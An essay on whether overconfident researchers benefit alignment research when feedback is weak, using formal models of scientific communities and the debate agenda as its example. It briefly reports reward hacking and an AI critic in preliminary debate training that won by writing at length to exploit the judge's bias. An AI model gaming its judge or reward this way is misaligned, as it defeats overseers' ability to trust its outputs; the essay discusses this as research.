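# Does Alignment Research Benefit from Overconfident Researchers When Feedback Is Weak?

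## The case for overconfident researchers and the feedback it relies on

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The field has no settled method, and researchers pursue many agendas at once, each a sustained research programme built on one idea of how to achieve or check alignment. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) uses some 800 links to map them. Someone has to keep each agenda going before anyone knows whether it works. Philosophers of science have argued that a community in that position can learn better if some members believe in their own approach more strongly than the evidence justifies. These philosophers mostly had in mind sciences in which experiments eventually settle the matter, which may not happen in alignment.

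Debate is one example of an agenda. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has an incentive to expose the other's errors. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, one system might answer Bali. The other might object that the passport won't arrive in time, and the first might reply that the express service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until it reaches a point the judge can settle. The agenda depends on one claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show where the claim holds.

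Eight years of experiments on debate have given mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates about unfamiliar scientific topics. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single AI adviser argue for one answer did not help. When weaker AI models were the judges, most settings showed no comparable gain. A reasonable person could be hopeful or doubtful about debate given such results, but they don't justify certainty that it works.

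### Credence, confidence and effort

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, such as 70% that it will rain tomorrow. A person is overconfident when their credence is higher, or harder to shift, than their evidence supports. For example, a forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance on a hundred mornings is overconfident if it rains on only sixty of those days. Overconfidence differs from being wrong about a single outcome, since a forecaster who gives rain a 60% chance has made no mistake if the day stays dry.

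A credence can be harder to shift without being higher. Suppose Anna has eaten at a café four times and had three good meals, while Ben has eaten there 400 times and had 300. Both have a credence of 75% that their next meal will be good. Now each has ten more meals, of which only two are good. If both simply count their meals, Anna's credence falls to 5 in 14, about 36%, and Ben's barely moves, to 302 in 410, about 74%. Ben's 400 earlier meals justify so small a change. If Anna's credence moved as little after only four earlier meals, she would be overconfident, even though her starting figure of 75% was exactly right.

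How much a piece of evidence should change a person's credence in a claim depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A smoke alarm that sounds in 95% of fires and on 1% of evenings without a fire has a ratio of 95. An alarm that sounds equally often with and without a fire has a ratio of 1, so hearing it should not change anyone's credence that there is a fire. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the new odds. A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so evidence with a ratio of 4 raises it to even odds, or 50%.

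A researcher can work hard on an idea that will probably fail without either kind of overconfidence. If two people have lost their keys and the kitchen is the most likely place, it makes sense for one of them to search the car, and she can search it thoroughly without believing the keys are there. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, considers this distinction between believing a theory and pursuing it, and finds that it doesn't solve the problem by itself. A scientist who wants only to hold true beliefs has little reason to spend years on a theory that is probably false. The choice starts to make sense once she also wants the community to reach the truth and knows that others are already working on the more likely theory.

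### Spreading effort across approaches

Ideally, a research community has transient diversity, in which its members pursue different approaches long enough to test each one and then agree on the best. Friends who have just moved to a new town do this if they eat at different restaurants for two weeks, compare notes and then all go to the best one. The eventual agreement matters as much as the diversity, because in formal models a group that keeps disagreeing indefinitely doesn't finish learning.

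The spread is fragile because research often resembles a bandit problem, in which one repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and learns about an option only by trying it. A diner whose first meal at a good restaurant happens to be bad may never go back, and so never find out that it is good. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves that groups can make the same mistake when their members always take what currently looks best, and that optimism makes such failures much rarer. But the optimism that helps is a generous view of options about which little is known. In the same model, narrow confidence intervals, the statistical counterpart of being too sure, are a cause of failure.

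History offers cases where researchers might have given up on a theory too soon. Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, points out that Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler reworked it, over six decades after its author died. Better accuracy could not have drawn Kepler to the theory, so he needed other grounds for putting the sun at the centre. Without someone who had such grounds, the theory would not have improved, and astronomers might have forgotten it. Kitcher adds the example of the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Kitcher writes that we may be grateful to a "stubborn minority".

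He also makes the point algebraically, using chemists who have two methods for finding the structure of an important molecule. If *n* of them use a method, it succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the method's intrinsic promise and *k* measures how quickly it benefits from additional chemists. With *N* chemists in total, the chance of success is highest when (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/(2*k*) of them use the more promising method and the rest use the other. For twenty chemists, *k* = 0.1, and promises of 0.6 and 0.3, the best split is about thirteen on the better method and seven on the worse, which gives about a 59% chance of success. If each chemist considered only which method was more likely to work, all twenty would choose the better one, and the chance would be 52%.

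Seven chemists would produce the ideal split by working on the weaker method, whether they wrongly thought it superior or knew it was weaker and chose it for a grant or the chance of sole credit. Kitcher's model also assumes that researchers can tell whether any answer a method delivers is correct, and this assumption will matter for alignment.

Karl Popper, usually a champion of criticism, also saw a role for the dogmatic scientist, because he held that scientists who give in to criticism too easily will never learn how strong their theories are. Rowbottom (2011), in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, replies that such dogmatism helps only when the theory is nearly right, and that a scientist could follow the rule "do not accept a refutation too easily" without being dogmatic. *Popper's Flirt with Dogmatism* objects that Popper had no objective measure of how much dogmatism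 is appropriate, and so no way to stop it from growing.

Overconfident people can also help by revealing what they know to others. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) explains a mechanism from the economists Bernardo and Welch. People choose in turn whether to adopt something, and each has a private hint about its worth and can see the earlier choices. If the second person's hint conflicts with the first person's choice, the evidence is balanced, so she may as well toss a coin. If the toss leads her to copy the first person, the third sees two people in agreement and follows them regardless of his own hint, and so does everyone after him. A second person who is slightly too sure of her own hint always acts on it, so her choice reveals it, and everyone from the third person on decides better on average. In this example, the others know that she overrates her hint. Colleagues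 who thought her confidence was justified would read too much into her choice.

It is doubtful that any of this requires false beliefs. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) uses simulations of science to show that a community harms its own learning by crowding around whatever currently appears successful. The damage is greatest where the outcome depends on the quality of the best solution found, as it largely does in the search for an alignment method. The decision to rely on a method is different, because a single bad choice may be what counts. An agent that correctly judged how unreliable its own assessments were would follow apparent success less closely. On this account, more accurate beliefs would be enough to reduce this crowding, though such self-knowledge may be the hardest part, according to the paper.

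### Making up for missing motivation

A community can know that somebody ought to examine a neglected possibility and still find nobody willing to do it. In the LessWrong post *Individual vs. Group Epistemic Rationality*, Wei Dai attributes this to knowledge being a public good. It benefits people who did nothing to produce it, so individuals who weigh only their own gain will produce too little. Dai thinks a spread of credences around the reasonable one helps, because people who are overconfident in an idea work harder on its applications and people who are underconfident in it work harder to find its flaws.

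He gives an example with 100 perfectly rational agents who cannot tax one another or enforce contracts cheaply. All of them give an idea a 99% chance of being true. Any agent can spend $1 to check the idea, and if it is flawed, learning of the flaw is worth $10 to each of them. A single agent expects to gain 1% of $10, or ten cents, and so does not check, although the group would expect to gain $10. An agent who irrationally gives the idea an 80% chance expects to gain $2 and does check. That agent is too sceptical of an accepted idea, but the calculation is the same for a researcher who gives a neglected agenda a 20% chance when the evidence supports 1%.

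Commenters on the post objected that an agent with accurate beliefs could do the same work as a mistaken one, because the work is worth doing; the hundred could take turns or roll a die. Someone replied that rolling a die also takes coordination, since each agent's only reason to risk drawing the work is that everyone else accepts the same risk. The discussion also included a blunter answer, "We actually can coordinate", which seems mostly right for organised research. Salaries and grants exist to pay for work whose benefits go to others. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes funding work on several alignment methods, including debate, and its alignment team plans to break promising agendas down to find their gaps. Longer horizons may also help. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), people who each make only one choice leave exploring to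 others, and the group can settle on an inferior option. If each person makes several choices, a little exploring becomes worthwhile for that person, and the group's exploring adds up.

Part of Dai's argument still holds despite the objection, because it concerns psychology more than incentives. People judge an argument as stronger when they already believe its conclusion. Someone paid to find the flaw in an idea she considers 99.9% certain will probably search less well than a sceptic on the same salary. Kuhn similarly thought that scientists would not take on the reigning theory's more esoteric puzzles unless they firmly believed in it. Rowbottom answers that people often do difficult things for external reasons, such as earning a living or a reputation. Those reasons explain why people turn up for work, but perhaps explain less well why they persist through years of failure. Dai did not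 claim that the existing spread of confidence was right, and allowed that it might be too wide.

*Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, an essay by Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discusses how to persist with "wicked" problems, whose goals keep changing and which offer no clear sign of progress. His examples include deciding which charity deserves a donation and whether life has got better over the centuries. In its first year, GiveWell planned to publish recommendations on five causes by Thanksgiving 2007, but the first appeared on December 6 and the last around the following May. Hubris is one of the vices Karnofsky recommends for such work. He argues that a writer who realises she cannot defend her thesis should stay convinced that she has something useful to say, even when she no longer knows what it is.

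This defence of overconfidence is narrower than it sounds. Karnofsky's hubris is about whether the work is worth continuing, and he treats the thesis as disposable. He tells writers to interrupt themselves, show weak arguments to colleagues early and change their claim when it fails, so a researcher could follow all his advice and still abandon her agenda within a week. His bravado doesn't require a false belief either, since he sets himself absurd deadlines, such as thirty hours for a draft, knowing that the draft is months away. He also warns that vices such as hubris help only people who are already open-minded and self-critical.

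### Four questions about feedback

The case for overconfident researchers relies on feedback to limit the harm when they are wrong. A feedback loop is the cycle of trying something, seeing how it turned out and changing course, as when someone adjusts a shower tap. Kitcher notes that the phlogiston theory of combustion was discredited by 1804, although nearly every chemist in Europe had favoured it thirty years earlier. The few who held out longest did chemistry little harm, because evidence kept accumulating without them. Feedback can be weak in four ways, which call for different remedies. Evidence may come too rarely, it may be a poor guide to whether an agenda is sound, it may be impossible to obtain safely, or people may be unable to recover after being wrong.

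The frequency of feedback is its easiest feature to picture. A tap that responds after a minute is harder to set than one that responds at once, but a patient person will manage it. Alignment researchers had to wait until 2026 for the first evidence that training AI systems through debate reduces reward hacking, in which a system learns to exploit its judge's errors instead of doing the task well. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

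Frequent results are of little use if they don't help distinguish a true hypothesis from a false one. As an invented example, an improvement like the one Carro and colleagues found might have an 80% chance of appearing if debate will still work for systems far more capable than their judges, and a 50% chance if it will not. The likelihood ratio would be 1.6, so a person who began at 50% should move to about 62%. The ratio is low because a judge's verdict shows who was convincing, which is only weakly related to who was right. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, the AI critic learned to win almost every exchange by writing at length, because the judge favoured long answers, and the team had to limit the critic's word count.

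Safety is a concern because the most informative test of alignment may be dangerous. The ground truth, meaning the fact a test tries to measure, is whether the system is aligned. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) says a developer would have to argue that a system able to pursue egregiously harmful courses of action will not do so of its own accord. Giving the system the opportunity would be informative but reckless. Researchers therefore use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the ground truth. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics problems because these have an answer key, which they kept out of the debate training and used to measure its results. They remark that nobody would need debate if the tasks that matter had such a key.

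Recovering from a mistaken agenda may be harder in alignment than it was in chemistry. Chemists who had backed phlogiston lost some years and changed their minds. Irving and colleagues warned that an unaligned system's behaviour and incentives are difficult to repair after training, and a developer that has built its products on a mistaken agenda may have to rework those products as well as change its mind.

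On one reading, these weaknesses defeat the case for overconfidence, because calibration matters most when evidence is unlikely to correct mistakes. The stubborn minority was harmless because evidence would eventually show whether it was wrong. Where evidence is scarce or ambiguous, a confident researcher stays confident and attracts funders and students who cannot check the claim either. The idea may then be built into a system whose failure is the first clear test of it.

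The history of Copernicus's system can also be read as support for overconfidence. For decades the system gave astronomers no gain in accuracy, and they might have dropped it if they had all waited for results before committing to it. An alignment agenda may likewise need ten years of work before it yields anything that outsiders can assess. Grants run out sooner than that, and researchers who give their own idea a 5% chance of success lose patience sooner too. Without encouraging results, researchers have to rely on their own confidence to keep going. This argument is strongest when evidence is slow but decisive, because researchers who persist will eventually learn whether the agenda works. If a failed agenda would produce much the same results as a sound one, persisting longer adds very little.

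## Formal models: how stubborn researchers can help a community

For most of the twentieth century, doctors treated stomach ulcers by reducing stomach acid. Two bacteriologists had suggested in 1875 that bacteria caused ulcers, and several researchers saw bacteria in the stomachs of humans and other mammals before 1900. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a leading American gastroenterologist, reported finding no bacteria living in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people. He concluded that contamination explained the earlier sightings, and for about twenty years few researchers looked again.

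Palmer had used a stain that shows the bacterium poorly. A silver stain shows it well, but pathologists mostly used it for nerve tissue. Robin Warren used the silver stain on a human stomach sample, and in 1979 he saw the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. He and Barry Marshall had so much trouble convincing their colleagues that Marshall drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Other groups then replicated the work, and the two men won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

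The philosopher Kevin Zollman told this story in 2010 to introduce a mathematical model of how research communities go wrong. In his telling, researchers sensibly moved to the theory that a large and careful study favoured, and the harm came from all of them moving at once. Zollman suggested that if some had believed in the bacterial theory too firmly for Palmer to convince them, they might have run their own studies and found the error sooner.

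One doctor, John Lykoudis, did believe in it that firmly. He began treating ulcer patients in Greece with antibiotics in 1958, by all reports very successfully. He could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. His persistence did little for medicine because his results never reached the people who could have used them.

The history may also be wrong in an important respect, because researchers had apparently dropped the bacterial theory of ulcers before Palmer's study. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) searched English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Of the 162 papers analysed, 145 contained the string "acid" and only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not reproduce their findings. Surgeons had meanwhile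 found that cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion seemed to work, and many doctors blamed stress.

If that is right, almost nobody in the field was pursuing the correct theory, and for longer than Zollman supposed, but the episode doesn't show one famous study leading the whole field astray. Radomski and colleagues add that a replacement example would be hard to find, because scientists who are about to reject a good hypothesis usually split into camps instead of abandoning it together. Real communities may therefore already have plenty of stubborn members, and the case for adding more rests mainly on the model.

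### Two methods and a network

In Zollman's model, a group of researchers faces a bandit problem with two methods, each with a fixed success rate. In every round, each researcher applies the method she currently thinks better 1,000 times and counts the successes. She then revises her estimates of both methods, using her own count and those of the colleagues she is linked to. Nobody tries the method she thinks worse just to learn about it. Zollman defends this as realistic because scientists are rewarded for present success, and people who can observe one another's experiments tend to leave the exploring to others.

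A researcher's belief about a method takes the form of a beta distribution, a curve that spreads her credence over success rates from 0 to 1. Two numbers, *α* and *β*, determine its shape and work like a tally of past successes and failures. Her estimate of the success rate is *α*/(*α* + *β*). After *s* successes in *n* trials, *α* becomes *α* + *s* and *β* becomes *β* + *n* − *s*. Anna and Ben updated their opinions of the café this way, Anna starting from a tally of 3 and 1 and Ben from 300 and 100.

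Zollman illustrates the effect with three researchers who start with the same estimate but hold it with different firmness. After all three see 8 successes in 12 trials, their estimates move to 0.6, 0.56 and 0.52. If they all started at 0.5, the first researcher's starting tally would be 4 successes and 4 failures, since (4 + 8)/(8 + 12) = 0.6. The second would have started with about 10 of each, and the third with about 44 of each. In the simulations, these starting tallies are drawn at random, not based on observations, so a researcher who draws a large one is overconfident.

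A researcher working alone can easily get stuck in this world. Suppose the two methods actually succeed 80% and 75% of the time, but she starts with estimates of 25% and 75%. She uses the second method, gets about the results she expected and never discovers that the first is better. In a group, a colleague with a higher opinion of the first method may try it and report results that everyone can learn from. The group fails if all its members give up on the better method before testing it enough.

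Zollman simulated seven researchers working with two methods, whose success rates were 0.5 and 0.499, and checked after 10,000 rounds whether all seven had identified the better one. The methods are very hard to tell apart. In 1,000 trials, the better one produces on average only one more success, and if one researcher tries each method for one round, the worse one comes out ahead about 47% of the time.

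He compared three patterns of communication. On a ring, each researcher sees only the results of her two neighbours. A wheel adds a central researcher who exchanges results with everyone, and in a complete network everyone sees all the results. When starting beliefs were weak, with *α* and *β* between 0 and 4, researchers on the ring identified the better method most often and those in the complete network least often.

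More information made the group less reliable because it made the members' opinions too similar. The first 1,000 trials far outweigh an initial tally of 4 and 4, so in a complete network everyone holds nearly the same opinion after one round. If the better method then has an unlucky run, all seven see it and may drop the method together. Since they learn about a method only when one of them uses it, they would then never find out that the run was unlucky. On a ring, the same run discourages only a few people. Someone farther around the ring keeps using the better method, and her results gradually persuade the others to return to it.

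The order reverses when researchers start with very firm beliefs. Zollman raised the upper limit on *α* and *β* in steps to 7,000. Little changed up to 1,000, and the three networks performed about equally at around 3,000. At the highest values, the complete network did best by far. An unlucky run of results could no longer sway everyone at once, so the researchers who favoured the better method kept testing it. Because everyone saw all the results, the evidence eventually outweighed even very firm mistaken beliefs.

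On the ring, the evidence arrived too slowly for that. A researcher might start with an imaginary tally of 6,300 successes and 700 failures for the worse method, a 90% success rate, and correctly put the better method at 50%. Under the model's updating rule, she needs about 2.8 million real trials of the worse method before her estimate of it falls below 50%. If all seven researchers test it and share their results, they produce that many in 400 rounds. On a ring she sees at most 3,000 trials a round, so she needs more than 900 rounds, and during that time she gives her neighbours no results about the better method. Many of these groups still hadn't reached agreement when the simulation stopped after 10,000 rounds, a limit Zollman considered generous, and he counted them as failures.

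Limited communication and firm beliefs can each produce transient diversity, but together they make it last too long. Zollman remarks that if the ulcer researchers had been both uninformed and dogmatic, they might still disagree today.

The stubbornness that helps in this model is fairly mild. Zollman's researchers give full weight to every result they see, and only their starting tallies make them slow to change their minds. Each researcher also draws her tallies independently, so their errors point in different directions. If all seven had started out overrating the same method, firmer beliefs would only have kept them on it longer. A field whose members trained in the same few places and read the same arguments might be closer to that case, where overconfidence would do nothing for diversity.

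### Researchers who ignore unwelcome results

Confident people often dismiss evidence against their view, which Zollman's researchers never do. Gabriel and O'Connor (2022), in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, added this habit to his model. When a colleague reports a result, the researcher calculates how probable it was, *λ*, given her prior beliefs. She accepts the result with probability *λ* to the power *t*, where *t* measures her intolerance, and otherwise ignores it. For example, if she thought a result had a 5% chance, she accepts it 5% of the time when *t* is 1 and 22% of the time when *t* is 0.5. When *t* is 0, she accepts every result. She always accepts her own results.

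Groups with more of this bias reached the correct consensus more often in every network shape that Gabriel and O'Connor tried. Their explanation is similar to Zollman's. The bias weakens the researchers' influence on one another, so the group takes longer to abandon either method.

This rule works partly by reducing how much everyone hears, as the ring did, and not only through confirmation bias, because it makes researchers ignore even results they expect. Each *λ* is the probability of one exact count out of 1,001 possible counts, which is small even for an unsurprising result. A researcher who is certain that a method works half the time gives exactly 500 successes in 1,000 trials a probability of only about 2.5%. With *t* at 0.5, she would ignore even that report about five times in six. Bias still helped when Gabriel and O'Connor tried a version that avoids this problem, in which the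 researcher considers only which method the data favour and accepts the data more readily the more she already believes in that method.

Stubbornness stopped helping when it was made absolute, in a further version of the model where researchers discard any result whose probability falls below a fixed threshold. Some groups then split permanently, with each side ignoring the data that would have changed its mind. The stricter the threshold, the more often groups split and the less often they agreed on the better method. High thresholds also left fewer individuals with true beliefs, although a low threshold did little harm and sometimes helped slightly.

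As long as every researcher has at least a small chance of accepting unwelcome results, the group will eventually agree, though mild bias always delays that agreement, sometimes dramatically. If some researchers have no chance of accepting them, the division can be permanent. Gabriel and O'Connor point out that mild and strong bias would have looked more alike if they had stopped all their simulations at some arbitrary moment. Someone watching a divided field from outside has the same difficulty, because a useful division that will end in agreement can look the same as a permanent one for a long time.

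### Whether the diversity needs stubborn people

These benefits appear only when the problem is hard. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran an earlier version of Zollman's model with a wider range of settings. With ten researchers and a success rate of 0.5 for the worse method, raising the better method's rate from 0.501 to 0.51 cut the ring's advantage over the complete network to less than two percentage points. At 0.525 the advantage vanished. More researchers or larger batches of data also shrank it. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and the ring found it in all of them, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977. Gabriel and O'Connor similarly report that confirmation bias helps a group little when the problem is easy.

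That limit does not necessarily favour overconfidence in alignment research just because the problem is hard, since "hard" has a narrow meaning here. It means that the methods perform almost equally well, or that data are scarce, so that chance can mislead people for a while. More trials always resolve that kind of difficulty, but they would not correct a test that measures the wrong thing.

For hard problems, Rosenstock and colleagues consider stubborn researchers a better remedy than poor communication, because everyone can still use all the data. They also mention two alternatives that don't require false beliefs. Researchers could sometimes explore a method they think is inferior, or the field could demand more evidence before accepting or rejecting a theory.

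Justin, Šešelja and colleagues tested the first alternative in *The Mix Matters*, using a model that separates what researchers believe from what they choose to work on. All the researchers share their data and opinions. In some groups they average their estimates when they disagree, while in others they learn from each other's data but ignore each other's opinions. When every researcher always worked on the method she thought better, the groups that ignored opinions found the better method more often. The researchers who averaged converged on the same view, so they all tested the same method and were easily misled together.

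When each researcher tried the other method with a probability of 0.5% per round, groups that averaged their opinions did as well as groups that held firm. Having researchers wait ten rounds before giving up a method that had come to look worse helped less. Both kinds of group improved, but those holding firm remained ahead. With a wait of fifty rounds, ten-member groups succeeded 95.7% of the time if they held firm and 93.1% if they averaged.

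In this model, holding firm means ignoring a colleague's opinion while accepting her data, which may be reasonable and is milder than overconfidence. The result still weakens the case for overconfident researchers. Continued testing of the neglected method protected the group, and a very small amount of deliberate testing was enough. An organisation could pay a few people to do this.

In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) recommend that funding bodies put most of their money into promising work and a smaller share into work that looks less promising. Where experts disagree about what is promising, funders could spread the money around by holding a lottery among the acceptable proposals. Wu and O'Connor also suggest compensating researchers who take on the less promising work, since they are less likely to earn credit for a discovery. They don't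 recommend encouraging stubbornness, because it can leave a community permanently divided and, as a deep-seated psychological trait, is hard to adjust to the right level.

The philosopher Carlos Santana is also doubtful. He argues that a community can get at least some of the disagreement and diversity it needs in ways that have fewer drawbacks than stubbornness. In his own simulations, stubbornness is scientifically valuable only when it still involves a willingness to change one's mind. Wu and O'Connor cite his further worry that scientists who stubbornly oppose a consensus may damage public trust in science.

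These alternatives do not answer one argument for overconfidence, Wei Dai's claim that belief affects how well people work. In Zollman's model and its successors, a researcher who doubts a method tests it as well as one who believes in it, because both run the same number of trials. If he is right, the models cannot show how much a community loses by paying sceptics to test a method in place of enthusiasts.

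### Four assumptions behind the result

In the models, a stubborn researcher does little lasting damage because evidence eventually corrects her. This result depends on four assumptions about her situation, none of which is obviously true of alignment research.

A researcher who applies a method 1,000 times can tell whether each attempt succeeded, so her count of successes is correct, though she may still draw the wrong conclusion from an unlucky count. Wu and O'Connor note that scientific evidence is often less clear than this, and that scientists can reasonably disagree about which theory a set of data supports. In the simulations in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, scientists can check a theory only against the data they have gathered, and they consistently overrate their own theories.

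Zollman's simulations also run for a great many rounds. In Rosenstock and colleagues' version of the model, researchers know that one method works half the time and ask whether the other works 50.1% or 49.9% of the time. If the higher figure is true, a typical batch of 1,000 trials has 501 successes, which favors that figure by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.008. Twenty such batches have a combined ratio of about 1.17, which a stubborn researcher would hardly notice, but a thousand have a ratio of nearly 3,000, which would convince almost anyone. Seven researchers working for 10,000 rounds run 70 million trials between them, so even very firm beliefs have time to change in Zollman's simulations.

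In these models, everyone agrees on what counts as success, and a success with one method is worth the same as a success with the other. Doctors choosing between ulcer treatments could come close to this, because they could check whether the ulcers came back. Supporters of rival alignment agendas may not agree on which test their agendas should pass. If each camp counts only successes by its own standard, more data can leave them as far apart as before.

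The last assumption is that an error does no damage beyond the round in which it happens. In Zollman's simulations, a researcher who picks the worse method loses on average one success in 1,000 trials and can switch in the next round. No result harms anyone outside the group or prevents the group from trying again. Wu and O'Connor mention nuclear weapons as a case where the test itself does serious harm, since each explosion contaminates the place where it happens. Zollman's scoring leaves out such harm. The group counts as a success if everyone has come round to the better method by the last round, even if a researcher was wrong for the 9,999 rounds before it.

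## Formal models: what changes when evidence is rare or ambiguous

Zollman's simulated researchers can change their minds over millions of trials. An alignment agenda might produce two informative results a year, and each might fit a mistaken agenda nearly as well as a sound one. A researcher's starting confidence then matters much more, because it helps determine how many years she spends on a mistaken agenda.

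### How long a mistaken researcher persists

Correction time is the time from commitment to a mistaken agenda until its supporters or funders change course. A simple formula shows what it depends on. Suppose a researcher's odds that her agenda is sound start at *O*, and she will quit when they fall to *Q*. Each result has a likelihood ratio of *L* against the agenda, so it divides her odds by *L*, and the number of results she needs before quitting is

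ln(*O*/*Q*) / ln(*L*),

rounded up to a whole number.

Imagine two researchers who would both quit at a credence of 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. One starts at 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence must cut her odds by a factor of 76. The other starts at 50%, and a factor of 4 is enough. With invented likelihood ratios and two results a year, they take this long to quit:

| Likelihood ratio of each result | Starting at 95% | Starting at 50% |
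|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 results, 2 years | 2 results, 1 year |
| 1.2 | 24 results, 12 years | 8 results, 4 years |
| 1.05 | 89 results, about 45 years | 29 results, about 15 years |
| 1 | never | never |

The more confident researcher always needs about three times as many results as her colleague. This adds a year when the results are informative, and eight or thirty years when they are weak.

Overconfidence can also mean giving evidence too little weight. If the researcher who starts at 50% treats each ratio of 1.2 as its square root, about 1.095, she needs 16 results instead of 8. Someone who starts at 95% and also discounts evidence this way needs 48 results, which would take 24 years.

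These figures are too optimistic, because they assume that every result counts against the mistaken agenda. Suppose instead that each result has a 60% chance of being disappointing if the agenda is mistaken and a 50% chance if it is sound. A disappointing result still gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2 against the agenda, but 40% of the results will be encouraging, and each of those gives a ratio of 1.25 in its favour. The researcher who starts at 95% now needs more than 200 results on average, and her colleague needs about 70. At two results a year, that would take her more than a century and her colleague about 35 years.

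In economics, Ba's *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) studies a similar rule, under which a person abandons her current model of the world only when the likelihood ratio in favour of a rival passes some threshold. She can keep a wrong model whatever rival she compares it with, even the true one, if the wrong model leads her to act in ways that never produce evidence against it. For example, an investor who is extremely pessimistic about shares keeps her money elsewhere and never sees the returns that would prove her wrong, whereas an extremely optimistic investor buys shares and gradually learns what they are worth.

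Ba also proves that a wrong model can survive every rival only if the person who holds it starts with firm beliefs. A research group that is sure a competing agenda is hopeless, and so never tries it, is in the pessimistic investor's position. The results it sees have a ratio of 1 on whether that agenda is hopeless, so more of them will not help settle the question.

### Why more tests may not help

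Running many weak tests works well if their errors are independent. Suppose a safe system passes every test and each test catches an unsafe system half the time. An unsafe system then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten tests, so passing all ten multiplies the odds of safety by 1,024. Someone who began at even odds should now be about 99.9% confident that the system is safe.

Now suppose all ten tests rely on one assumption, such as that the system behaves the same way in testing as in use. If there is a 20% chance that this assumption fails and lets an unsafe system pass everything, the probability that an unsafe system passes all ten is 0.2 + 0.8/1,024, or about 0.201. Passing them raises the odds of safety only about fivefold, so someone who began at even odds should be 83% confident that the system is safe. She would have reached 77% after three tests and would still be at 83% after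 a thousand.

The numbers are invented, but a published analysis uses the same reasoning. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) considers witnesses who each pick a suspect out of a police line-up. It puts the chance that a witness picks the suspect at 52% if he is guilty and about 13% if he is innocent. It then adds a 1% chance that the police ran the line-up so badly that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can then establish guilt with 95% certainty.

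After the first few witnesses agree, further agreement even lowers confidence in the suspect's guilt. Real witnesses often fail to recognise a guilty man, so ten identifications in a row suggest that something is wrong with the line-up. In the safety example, further passes stop adding confidence but don't reduce it, because a safe system is expected to pass every test. If good tests sometimes raised false alarms about safe systems, a long run of passes would be suspicious too.

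The same problem affects plans to protect people by combining several alignment techniques. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the safeguards fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail under the same conditions, all ten fail together 10% of the time. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques, including debate, against seven general ways techniques can fail, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how often real safeguards would fail together.

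Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often prioritize techniques with unusual weaknesses, even over more reliable ones. For example, if five of the ten invented tests relied on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption had an independent 20% chance of failing, passing all ten would raise the odds of safety almost twentyfold. Someone who began at even odds would become 95% confident of safety, compared with 83% if all ten tests shared one assumption. Having several research agendas doesn't provide this benefit if researchers judge them all by the same kind of test.

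### Results with more than one explanation

*Dimensionality and Disagreement* (Loh and Phelan, 2017) describes two economists who learn that growth was sluggish after a government stimulus package. One concludes that stimulus doesn't work, and the other that the economy was in much worse shape than anyone thought. Neither disputes the growth figure, but growth depends on both the state of the economy and the effect of the stimulus, and they can't separate the two from a single figure.

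In Loh and Phelan's model, two hidden factors each produce a success or a failure in every round, and people see only the total number of successes. A total of two or zero shows what each factor did. When the total is one, people tend to credit the factor they already trusted more. Someone who gave the first factor an 80% chance of succeeding in that round and the second a 40% chance should, after seeing one success, revise those chances to about 86% and 14%. Someone who started with the opposite opinions should revise them to about 14% and 86%.

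If both factors are good or both are bad, everyone reaches the truth after many rounds, because two successes or two failures are then common enough to correct mistaken views. But if one is good and the other bad, and the two are otherwise alike, more evidence makes the disagreement worse, and each person eventually becomes certain of whichever view she favoured at the start, even if she favoured it only slightly.

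The people in the model grow more certain because they store a separate credence for each factor and forget how the two are connected. Someone who remembered the connection would know that the evidence fits two explanations equally well and would keep her original credence in each. Two such people might still disagree forever, but neither would have reason to become more certain.

Alignment experiments can leave the same ambiguity. Carro and colleagues found that debate mostly failed to help weaker AI judges. A supporter of debate could blame the judges, while a sceptic could blame the method. Repeating the experiment with equally weak judges might only make both more confident. Varying the judges while keeping the method fixed would better distinguish these explanations.

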